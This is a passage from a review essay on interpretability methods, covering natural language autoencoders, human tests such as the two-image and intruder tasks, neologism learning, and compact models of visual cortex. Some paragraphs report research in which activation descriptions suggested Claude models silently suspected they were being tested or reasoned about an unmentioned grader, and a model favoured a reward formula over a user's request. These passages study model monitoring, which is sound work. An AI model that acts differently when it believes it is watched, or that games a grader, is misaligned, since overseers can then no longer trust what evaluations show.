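Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can be good enough to recover an activation and still describe it wrongly. In their imagined example, one part of the text lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The other part claims that the state is the model "deciding to soften bad news". Deleting this claim, or replacing it with a false one that shifted the reconstruction no further from the target, would not worsen the score.

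The summaries in the first stage of training describe only the input text, yet they already recover 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. Its texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip works, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear classifiers identified the kind of input an activation came from better than the texts did.

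Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the texts make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. A text might correctly say that a passage is about Korean history but name a book the passage never mentions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score is at least loosely related to truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about the input are, on average, simply the ones closest to the activation. The deletion test covered only claims about the input, so it gives no direct evidence about claims such as "deciding to soften bad news".

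The intervention experiments are better evidence for the descriptions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. The description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description to make it about a mouse, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation at that point. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half the attempts.

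In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing the explanation from "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized", and steering with the difference, produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. Unlike the edit to "mouse", this one didn't insert the desired answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile and apparently could not be reproduced through the model's public interface.

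Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection, but they attribute the evidence for it to the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also offer a weaker interpretation of the second experiment, in which the difference vector may carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as it would to an instruction that even numbers are penalized. On this view, the result doesn't settle whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer.

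Their objection to the score is sound, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree, since they recommend treating the texts as hypotheses and checking them by other means. In one respect, the steering results support a stronger interpretation than Šekrst and Geld's, because they show that the wording can lead to a correct prediction about behaviour. But they don't test every part of the wording. A text that said only "this passage is about rabbits" would also become a text about mice after the same edit, and steering with it might change the rhyme just as often. Comparing the two would show whether the words about planning contribute to the effect.

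Independent evidence sometimes confirms a text. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language well before it began to answer. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found questions that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

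Such confirmation is harder to get when the claim is about something nobody can observe. The texts also suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They suggested this less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the texts were right. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. A description of what a visual neuron responds to can have the same problem, if "eye" and "dark disc with a highlight" fit nearly all the same photographs.

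The question matters in practice because developers already use these texts to check models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes researchers using them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents it as turning Claude's "thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld think this framing encourages readers to trust the descriptions too much.

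*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a text separately, and Šekrst and Geld propose doing this by intervention. The experimenter edits a single claim and reconstructs the activation again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does change, the experimenter can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Separating two rival descriptions of the same state also requires a situation in which they predict different behaviour, just as separating "eye" from "dark disc with a highlight" requires a picture that fits only one of them.

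## Testing whether people grasp a unit without words

People can show that they understand a unit by predicting how it will respond, without describing it. In most such tests, they look at examples that activate the unit and then choose which new ones will also activate it. They can pass by recognising a pattern that has no name, even if every verbal explanation of it scores badly. These tests also work for units that respond to a curve or a texture, whereas tests that ask people to name the object in a synthesised image do not. It is hard to tell what people knew when they chose correctly.

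### The two-image task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard version of this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. One side of the screen shows participants nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, and participants pick the one they think also activates the unit strongly. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

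The units came from GoogLeNet, an image-classification network also known as Inception V1. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic preferred images. With no examples, they scored close to chance, so they weren't just picking the more striking photograph. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew image-classification networks well did no better than those who didn't.

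Ordinary photographs helped people more than synthetic images, which is a little awkward for research based on preferred images. Even with a single photograph, people chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 65% with a single synthetic image.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible. They took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's response range, which makes the choice much easier than with two photographs picked at random.

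In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the same task to compare nine networks. They collected 133,310 responses on 767 units from more than 1,900 crowd workers, and analysed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks differed more than tenfold in size, and their accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but none had units easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest network.

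### Less extreme images

A score of 80% depends on using the extreme photographs. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same examples but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's responses. About 13,000 of the 1.3 million training photographs would activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. A unit's score with the extreme photographs was also a poor predictor of how far its score would fall.

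The harder version could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down, because examples from the top wouldn't show people what causes the weaker responses. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted how often each level of response occurred, and found a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the strong end. This rules out the most obvious form of the problem, but a smooth hump can still combine responses to several unrelated things.

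The easy version therefore tests whether people know which images bring the unit close to its maximum response. It provides little evidence about the lower level sets (images that produce equal but weaker responses), where most photographs fall.

### Replacing the human judges

Human answers are expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to predict them from computed measures of how similar two images look. Klindt and colleagues defined an *interpretability index*, the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. To check the similarity measure against people, they had a program take the two-image task. For each new photograph, the program found the most similar of the nine strongly activating examples, then picked the photograph with the closer match.

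They then compared the program's choices with those people had made in the 2023 experiment. Agreement, measured as the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), reached 0.71 for units in the earlier layers of a ResNet50 but was lower in later layers. The comparison tested the similarity measure, not the index built on it.

A later program predicts people much better. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer similarity measure, which its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. For each new photograph q, the program computes

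Δ(q) = (average similarity to the activating examples) − (average similarity to the others),

and it favours the photograph with the larger Δ. The unit's score is the average probability that the program gives to the right answer over 20 trials.

This score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy across the units from the 2023 experiment. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so noise would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. In a harder test, the program selected the 42 units it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks. People had not judged any of these units before. A new group of 236 participants found the "easy" units easier than a random selection and the "hard" ones harder.

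Because they did not need paid participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to score lower (correlation −0.54).

They also scored a ResNet-50 throughout its training. Its units scored above chance even before training, apparently because many responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then slowly declined, perhaps because the network replaced simple features with more complex ones. A unit can therefore be easy to predict without having learned anything, so the score of an untrained copy is a more useful baseline than 50% for judging what a network has learned.

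### Simulated judges for the visual cortex

Klindt and colleagues also applied their program to brain recordings, including responses from 449 sites in monkey inferotemporal cortex to 1,379 pictures. Vinken and colleagues used these monkey recordings to study face cells. Klindt and colleagues compared single sites with directions in the activity of the whole population. To find the directions, they grouped pictures that evoked similar activity and used the centre of each group as a direction.

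The program chose correctly more often for directions than for single sites at every level of difficulty. Some directions responded most to faces, others to keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage for directions in 159 neurons from a face-selective area and in brain scans of people.

These results suggest that single neurons may be the wrong units to interpret, but the evidence is indirect. No one was tested on these neurons, and the similarity measure had matched human results only for early layers of an artificial network, whereas inferotemporal cortex comes late in the visual pathway. The grouping also produced more interpretable directions in untrained artificial networks, so part of the advantage may come from sorting the pictures into similar groups, whether or not the brain uses those directions.

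Human judges have confirmed a similar advantage in artificial networks. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) gave the two-image task to 481 people and compared units with directions that a different method had found in the same layers. People did consistently better with the directions, especially in deeper layers. But when Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used their program to compare a network's own units with SAE features, they found no systematic difference. The two studies used different methods to find directions, and only one used human judges, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

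### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the approach to language models, partly because they did not want to assume that every interpretable feature has a short verbal meaning. Each trial shows a judge five 32-token excerpts, four of which activate a given SAE feature. The judge has to find the fifth, the intruder, which activates some other feature but not this one. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

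In the four genuine excerpts, marks show which tokens activate the feature. The intruder has about as many marks, but they are on random tokens. The genuine excerpts in a trial come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so the test can measure how well people do with weak activations as well as strong ones.

The features came from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. For 56 features, human judges found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the activations were strongest. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. For most of these features, then, a person can tell from a few examples what belongs, without a written explanation.

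Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges. They had much more experience with such features than most people, and could learn about a feature from one trial to the next, although they shuffled the trials to limit this. They saw most features in only 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials, judges whose true accuracy on a feature is 65% could easily score 53% or 77%, so the average across features is more reliable than the score for any one feature.

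A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, took the same test. Its scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.84 across the 56 features and were generally somewhat lower. This suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. In a smaller check with 40 features, two human judges agreed with each other at 0.87, and the model agreed with them at 0.86 and 0.69. Comparing the excerpts with a small text-similarity model needs much less computation, but its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48.

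In a variation of the test, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one did so more strongly or more weakly than the others. If a feature only detects whether something is present, the strength should not matter and accuracy should stay near 20%. The judge, a version of the language model Llama, was right 51% of the time when it had to find a weak excerpt among four of the strongest. When it had to find a strong excerpt among four weak ones, it was right about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the weak excerpts differ so much from one another that a strong one doesn't stand out. The result agrees with what happened to people when the photographs became less extreme, since knowing a feature's strongest examples does not mean knowing its whole range.

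### How the pass mark changes the count

Studies often report how many features are interpretable, and that number depends heavily on the pass mark. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the intruder test on Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Each excerpt was a stretch of 33 amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no people took part.

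They tested 141 SAE features, typically with 42 trials each. The table compares two possible pass marks.

| Pass mark | Correct answers needed in 42 trials | Features that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Better than guessing (p < 0.05) | 14 (33%) | 61 of 141 (43%) |
| At least half correct | 21 (50%) | 17 of 141 (12%) |

Guessing would lift only about seven of the 141 features over the lower mark, so most of the 61 probably have a pattern that the judge can partly detect. But a feature can pass the lower mark even if the judge misses the intruder two times out of three. Jedryszek and Crook used the higher mark throughout, which is reasonable if "interpretable" means that one can rely on the pattern. The higher mark also excluded a feature that scored 42% but turned out to be real by another measure. When this feature fired on the two amino acids that usually hold zinc in place, it did so at known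 zinc-binding sites about six times as often as expected by chance.

A problem with the judge can also cause a low score. For 20 features that each respond to one kind of amino acid, the judge scored 17% when its answers were limited to 16 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, it could reason before answering and scored 97%.

The features that passed may have done so simply because of which amino acids were marked. A rule based only on that information was right in 36% of trials, slightly more often than the judge, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the judge also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the most common marked amino acid was the same in the intruder and the genuine excerpts, the judge did no better than guessing.

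One of the 17 features fires on the amino acid histidine. About half of the histidines it fires on belong to a short sequence found in certain enzymes, roughly a hundred times the share among all histidines. A judge can find the intruder by noticing that the other four excerpts have marks on histidine. But the feature fires strongly on only 0.3% of all histidines, so someone who took "histidine" to be the pattern would pass the test and then wrongly predict strong firing on nearly every histidine.

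### What a correct choice proves

The choice of distractor affects every test of this kind. In the histidine example, the intruder differs from the other excerpts in an obvious way, so the judge can pick it out without noticing the surrounding sequence. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders with the same amino acids, which would force the judge to look at the context.

As with fuzzing, the positions of the marks can give the answer away. Jedryszek and Crook calculated that if they placed the intruder's marks at random, a rule that picked the excerpt with no mark at its centre would be right 80% of the time without using the amino acids. They avoided this by copying the positions of the marks from a real excerpt. Paulo and Belrose used random positions. Their excerpts may not have had the same giveaway at the centre, but random marks in a sentence could still look odd to a reader who doesn't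 know what the feature is.

People can also solve the two-image task by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept the nine least activating examples but replaced the nine strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates the unit strongly. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, presumably because one of the two images they were choosing between resembled the least activating examples.

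Baselines matter when comparing networks. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and get gains of 23 and 27 points, which reverses the order. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. The gains are 23 out of a possible 40 points and 27 out of a possible 46, a little under 60% in both cases. So neither the ResNet-50's original lead nor the reversal is convincing.

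Even without elimination, a person may choose correctly by using a cue that usually accompanies the real one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Most photographs with feathers show birds, so someone who thinks the unit responds to beaks, or to birds against the sky, will usually pick the right photograph. Separating these explanations requires photographs of feathers without a bird, or of a bird with its feathers hidden.

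Polysemantic units can pass too, although Colin and colleagues expected in their 2024 study that a mixed set of examples would make the task ambiguous and lower people's accuracy. Suppose the nine examples are five cars and four cats, and the new photographs show a cat and a lamp. Let the similarity be 0.9 for two pictures of the same kind of thing and 0.2 otherwise. The cat's nearest match scores 0.9 and the lamp's scores 0.2, so a participant who compares nearest matches would choose the cat. Averaging over all nine examples gives the same choice, by 0.51 to 0.2. The task becomes difficult only if the examples are so varied that the correct photograph resembles none of them.

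Klindt and colleagues' index does give the mixed unit a lower score. If a unit's top five images are three cars and two cats, the average similarity between pairs is 0.48, compared with 0.9 if all five are cars. But the index also gives lower scores to units with broad invariances. If a unit responds to a shape in any colour and texture, its top images will look very different from one another, and it may score no better than the unit for cars and cats. With any measure based on resemblance, a low score could mean that the images have nothing in common or that they share something the measure doesn't capture.

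### Asking where

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues remove the distractor to try to stop participants from answering by elimination. Participants study examples of an SAE feature, with heatmaps that show where it fires, and then click where they think the feature fires in one new image. The click is scored from 0 to 1 by its rank on the new image's heatmap, scaled so that a spot with average activation scores 0.5. For example, if average activation is at the 70th percentile of the image and the click lands at the 85th, the click is halfway from average to the top and scores 0.75.

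In a separate test, people described features in their own words. A program measured how well each description fitted the images and how closely people's descriptions agreed. The whole study covered features from six vision transformers and 13,400 responses from 377 people. Networks that did well on the clicking test also tended to do well on the description test, with correlations of 0.84 for fit and 0.82 for agreement.

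This is the most direct comparison so far between recognising a feature and naming it. It suggests that the two often go together, but the correlations are between averages for six networks. Colin and colleagues point out that a single feature can fire in a predictable place and still be impossible to describe, and the averages don't show how common such features are. People's confidence didn't help to find them either, since people were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, which came last on clicking and on agreement.

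People can also click in the right place without understanding the feature, since many photographs contain one prominent object and many features fire somewhere on it. A control group that saw no examples would show how well a person could do by always clicking on the object.

### A version that tests an invariance

None of these tests directly measures whether people know what a unit ignores. The right answer usually looks more like the examples than the wrong one does, so people can do well by judging general resemblance. In a test of an invariance, resemblance should lead to the wrong answer in half of the trials.

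The test requires two kinds of image. The first is far from the examples but on the same level set, and searches such as Stretch-and-Squeeze are designed to find images like this. The second is a near miss, which looks much like one of the examples but produces a clearly different response. Reversing the two objectives of Stretch-and-Squeeze finds near misses.

The model complex cell shows how the trials would work. Its response is 9 to any grating of amplitude 3, whatever the phase. Suppose people see three such gratings as examples, at phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, along with some patterns that excite the cell less. The table gives distances between points in the plane of the two filter outputs. These distances are proportional to the differences between the images.

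| Trial | Right answer | Distance from nearest example | Wrong answer | Distance from nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far match against near miss | Amplitude 3, phase 60° (response 9) | 3.0 | Amplitude 2, phase 0° (response 4) | 1.0 |
| Near match against far miss | Amplitude 3, phase 10° (response 9) | 0.5 | Amplitude 1, phase 60° (response 1) | 2.6 |

Someone who always picks the more similar image gets every trial of the second kind right and every trial of the first kind wrong. Someone who has worked out the trick and always picks the less similar image gets the reverse result. Both score 50% overall, so the experimenter should report the two accuracies separately and judge understanding by the lower one.

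In this example, people could also pass the test by always choosing the grating with more contrast, without noticing that the stripes need to be at a certain angle. The near misses should therefore differ from the examples in several ways, and some should have the same contrast but a different angle. People also have to be able to see the differences, which a short test with pairs of images could confirm beforehand.

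One could distinguish an invariance from a mixture of unrelated preferences by leaving a group of images out of the examples and then testing people on it. If a unit responds to both cars and cats, people who have seen only cars will have no reason to choose a cat. If it responds to a shape in any colour, people who have seen the shape in red, green and blue may well choose it in yellow. Success on the missing group would be good evidence that people had found something the groups share, but failure wouldn't prove that the unit is polysemantic, since some patterns may be visible only when all the groups are there.

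The test would need about 70 answers per unit for each kind of trial to have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 65% from guessing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected 30 per unit. For a biological neuron, the images would come from a digital twin, and the experimenter should confirm in the animal that the far matches keep most of the response and the near misses lose it.

The same trials could measure how much a verbal explanation conveys. One group would see the example images, and another would see only a phrase such as "stripes at this angle, in any position", with the angle drawn beside it. If the first group did well and the second did not, people would be able to recognise the invariance, but not from that phrase. Researchers would want to try several phrases, including some written by people who had done well with the images, before concluding that no phrase could name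 it.

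## What should count as an interpretable feature

Researchers disagree about whether a feature is interpretable if people can learn to recognise its invariance but no phrase conveys it. Five positions appear in the literature. Some conflict over facts that an experiment could settle, and others mainly reflect different uses for an explanation.

### A meaning in a few words

The view that an interpretable feature must have a short verbal meaning is easier to find in researchers' methods than in their arguments. Paulo and Belrose question this view in their study of the intruder test and attribute it to two papers, one of them their own. That earlier paper, *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), relied on a single-sentence explanation of each feature.

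The other work they cite, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), does not quite make this assumption. It defines an explanation as a statement that gives some information about a phenomenon, and adds that it is "typically" in natural language. But it measures an explanation's length in bits and treats the activations of SAE features as explanations. For example, an SAE for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. Identifying one feature takes log₂ 25,000 = 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes another 7, so the description takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The SAE's description loses some information but is about a quarter as long.

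This works even if none of the 65 features has a name. Ayonrinde and colleagues do require that a person can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. They also accept that, strictly, one should then put the features into words, but they set no limit on how many words that should take.

Lad and colleagues come closer to defending the criterion. They argue that a model can predict which images drive a neuron without revealing what the neuron encodes, and they want a compact description that people can understand. The best argument for using words is that people can share, check and reason with them. Hernandez and colleagues could search MILAN's descriptions for units linked to text and delete those units. Huang and colleagues could show that "days of the week" was wrong for one neuron because the phrase covers Thursday. A set of example images doesn't give such a definite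 prediction.

The rewriting experiment shows how much a one-sentence description of a feature can leave out. Paulo and Belrose trained a *transcoder*, a network similar to an SAE, to reproduce what one layer of a small language model does. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. A second language model read the sentence describing each feature, along with some text, and estimated how active the feature should be. Even if it had correctly rejected 99% of the inactive features, it would have switched on about 327 by mistake on each token, ten times the number that should be active. It rejected about 80%, which would mean more than 6,500 mistakes per token.

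Paulo and Belrose therefore rescaled the estimates so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. This removed many of the mistakes but also many correct detections. When they replaced the real activations with the rescaled estimates, the small model predicted text about as badly as it did with the transcoder's output set to zero.

They blame the lack of detail in the explanations and suggest comparing closely related features to make the explanations more specific. The result is therefore not evidence against language in general. The test is also very demanding for any kind of understanding. A person who had learned all the features from examples and wrongly accepted 1% of the inactive ones would also make 327 mistakes. A phrase that is far too vague for rebuilding a layer may still be good enough for finding features worth a closer look.

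### Recognition without words

Paulo and Belrose now call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and so tell which inputs activate it. Klindt and colleagues take a similar view and treat interpretability as a matter of measuring human judgement, because nobody has given necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories. The standard example, from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is the word "game". Chess, football and patience share no single defining property, yet people use the word without difficulty, so it seems unreasonable to demand a definition of a texture before accepting that people understand it.

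Paulo and Belrose's definition has two parts, but the intruder test measures only the second. A judge can pick the right excerpt without understanding the feature, as with the SAE feature that fires on only a few histidines. Two people who both pass may also have different ideas of the feature, and if neither puts their idea into words, they may never find out that they disagree. Someone who holds this view can reply that a harder test would separate the two ideas. That seems right, but the criterion would then require more than the scores researchers have reported so far show.

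Klindt and colleagues have some evidence that human judgement is not too subjective to be a scientific standard. They compared recordings of face-selective neurons with networks trained to separate the independent factors that vary across pictures of faces. Neurons that closely matched one of these factors also tended to score well on the two-image task. This suggests that easily recognised features correspond to something in the structure of the images, although a program did the task in place of a person.

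### A larger vocabulary

If we can't describe an invariance because we lack the words, we could invent new ones. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose *neologisms*, or new words, both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people lack.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The method adds a new token to the vocabulary and uses it in prompts, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new token's embedding to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones. The rest of the model doesn't change, so it behaves exactly as before when the new token is absent.

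The training data for the length word combined a wide range of instructions with a request to ensure that the answer had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. The new word replaced "ensure" in each request. Preferred answers met the limit, and rejected answers didn't. On instructions not used in training, Google's model Gemma never met the limits when the request was in ordinary English, but it met them much more often with the new word.

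For their diversity word, Hewitt and colleagues had a stronger model write a series of answers to each instruction, each meant to differ from the earlier ones. If the prompt asked for the second answer, the second was preferred and the first rejected. They tested the word by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten attempts (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Without the word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts gave it only about a 20% chance. Adding the word made its guesses more varied and success much more likely.

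People gained more control from both words but learned nothing new, since they already knew what length and variety are. They did learn something from a third word. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and graded them, and the researchers trained a new word for "good" on the highest-graded and lowest-graded answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma's average grades for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

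This showed the researchers something about what Gemma grades highly. But they learned it by reading the answers, and they might have learned much the same by sorting ordinary answers by grade. The word's advantage is that they could combine it with "extremely" and "not" to ask for new cases.

A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), shows the difference between steering and understanding much more clearly. The researchers trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and tested its replies by putting them into the prompt in place of the word.

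Gemma gave "lack" as one of the synonyms for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini, a different model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person can use one to control a model without knowing what it means to the model or why it works.

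Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. They are easier to read, but a description can score highly and still give the wrong meaning. The description of the word for incorrect answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself. It includes instructions to write random words, misspell things and refuse to engage, which may produce worse answers than the ones the word was trained on.

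Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They think a new word will help only if the learner is able to grasp the concept, and they cite an experiment in which four leading chess grandmasters learned new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. They also think an unfamiliar label helps even before anyone understands it, because a familiar one encourages people to assume too much. For example, the graded responses of "face cells" to clocks and apples would be less surprising if the cells had a more neutral name.

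They consider the objection that existing words are enough if we use more of them. They agree that a long description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that understanding depends on them, and they have partly conceded that ordinary language is sufficient.

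### A compact equation or model

Scientists often explain things without using everyday phrases. As Lad and colleagues point out, Gabor functions describe V1 neurons well, and each function needs only a few numbers for position, size, angle, stripe width and phase. *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* calls its equation for V1 tuning "parsimonious" and "interpretable", though the equation's main novelty is an adjustable exponent.

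Such short equations are harder to find for V4. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, therefore looked for the smallest network that could still predict each neuron's responses. They started with a model of 60 million parameters and obtained compact models with about 12,000, or 5,000 times fewer (the laboratory's announcement gives a smaller reduction). Their earlier version, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), describes the procedure. They trained a much smaller network for each neuron on the large model's predictions for 12 million photographs, then removed filters that contributed little until accuracy had dropped by about 5%. The median compact model had 164 filters and explained 55% of the variance in the neuron's responses, compared with 60% for the large model.

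The compact models also predicted effects that no one could have predicted from knowing only that a neuron preferred dots or curves. Cowley and colleagues used the models to alter photographs by an average of at most 4% of the range from black to white, so as to raise or lower a neuron's response. The altered photographs looked much like the originals, but they changed the responses of real V4 neurons in the predicted directions.

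A model with 12,000 parameters may still be too complicated to count as an explanation. Cowley and colleagues themselves ask whether neuroscientists have "simply replaced one complicated system in vivo with another in silico". Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about the worm *C. elegans*: biologists have mapped all the connections in its nervous system and still don't understand how it works. The parts can also interact, so counting them understates the difficulty. For example, 164 filters form 13,366 possible pairs. This is why Ayonrinde and colleagues require features that people can understand separately, as well as a short description.

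Cowley and colleagues answer that they could look inside the small models and find out how they work. All the filters of one model fit into a single diagram. The models for different neurons had similar filters in their early stages and differed mainly in how they combined the outputs, a step they call consolidation. For a neuron that detects dots, they worked out how consolidation produces this preference and proposed a circuit that experimenters can look for in the brain. This explains a lot, but the explanation comes from analysing the model. A compact model that nobody had analysed would still meet the criterion because of its size, but it would explain much less.

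### Useful features that nobody can read

Wang and Ponce suggest that units "just learn useful features" and signal how far an image is from those features, "regardless of interpretability". On this view, nothing in training or evolution favours features that people can describe, so we should not be surprised to find some that they can't. This is mainly a claim about what to expect, and it is less useful as a standard because it doesn't separate interpretable features from uninterpretable ones.

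The argument is plausible but easy to take too far. Useful features can also be readable, since people and networks often have to tell apart the same objects. Klindt and colleagues ask why gradient descent or evolution would make any neurons interpretable. They offer the possible reason that each unit applies its threshold to its own activity and not to a mixture of several units, which could encourage single units to represent meaningful things. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise, which also suggests that readability depends on how a network learns.

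A failure to find an account also does not show that none exists. Wang and Ponce themselves propose a fairly compact one, that a unit signals distance from a preferred image. Their position is most convincing as a warning against assuming that a name must exist.

### Four cases

The table applies the five positions to four invariances. The first is a loop along which an object's hue rotates. The second is a mouse neuron's tolerance for shifts of texture in one part of its receptive field but not in the other. The third is a path along which a ball gets redder as it gets flatter. The fourth is an image that looks like noise but matches a photograph in a late layer of a standard network.

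| Position | Hue circle | Two-part receptive field | Redder and flatter ball | Late-layer metamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few words | Yes | For the type of change, but not for the texture or pattern | Not for the path, though its features have names | No |
| Recognition | Very likely | Likely | Unclear | No, at least without training |
| New words | Unnecessary | Useful | Possible, but with little use | Unlikely to help people |
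| Compact equation or model | Yes, with hue as an angle | Yes, but the equation contains images | Yes | Not so far |
| Useful, readable or not | Readable by good luck | Readable by good luck | No name expected | No name expected, and perhaps not useful |

The verdicts on recognition in the first three columns are guesses, because the studies of the hue circle and the two-part neurons did not test people, and the ball is an invented example.

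The hue circle easily meets every standard, so it can't help us choose between them. The two-part receptive field is more informative because different standards apply to different parts of the explanation. A sentence conveys how the image may change, and pictures convey the texture and the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues also introduced the term "bipartite invariance", which is roughly what Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend doing. The term is useful because it applies to many neurons and comes with a formula that others can test.

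For the ball, the answer depends on whether we are judging the path or the unit. The path has no ordinary name, but the unit's features do, and x² + y² = 1 describes the path exactly. We could invent a word for the path, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that successful words apply in many situations. Nobody needs a word for the exact placement of the chairs around a table, to use their example. A word for one path among thousands would also apply in too few situations.

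The metamer doesn't meet the demand for a compact equation. Its condition, "the same activations in this layer", is short, but nobody can apply it without the network, which has millions of parameters. Ayonrinde and colleagues account for this by counting the decoder, which turns a description back into activations, as part of an explanation's length. A new word is unlikely to help either, since Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim themselves expect people to remain unable to reason about adversarial examples, which also exploit differences between human and machine perception.

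Metamers also challenge the idea that units learn what is useful. Feather and colleagues concluded that many of these invariances are specific to one network, so they may be by-products of training that don't help with the task. If so, the lack of a readable account would have a different cause from the one Wang and Ponce propose.

### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

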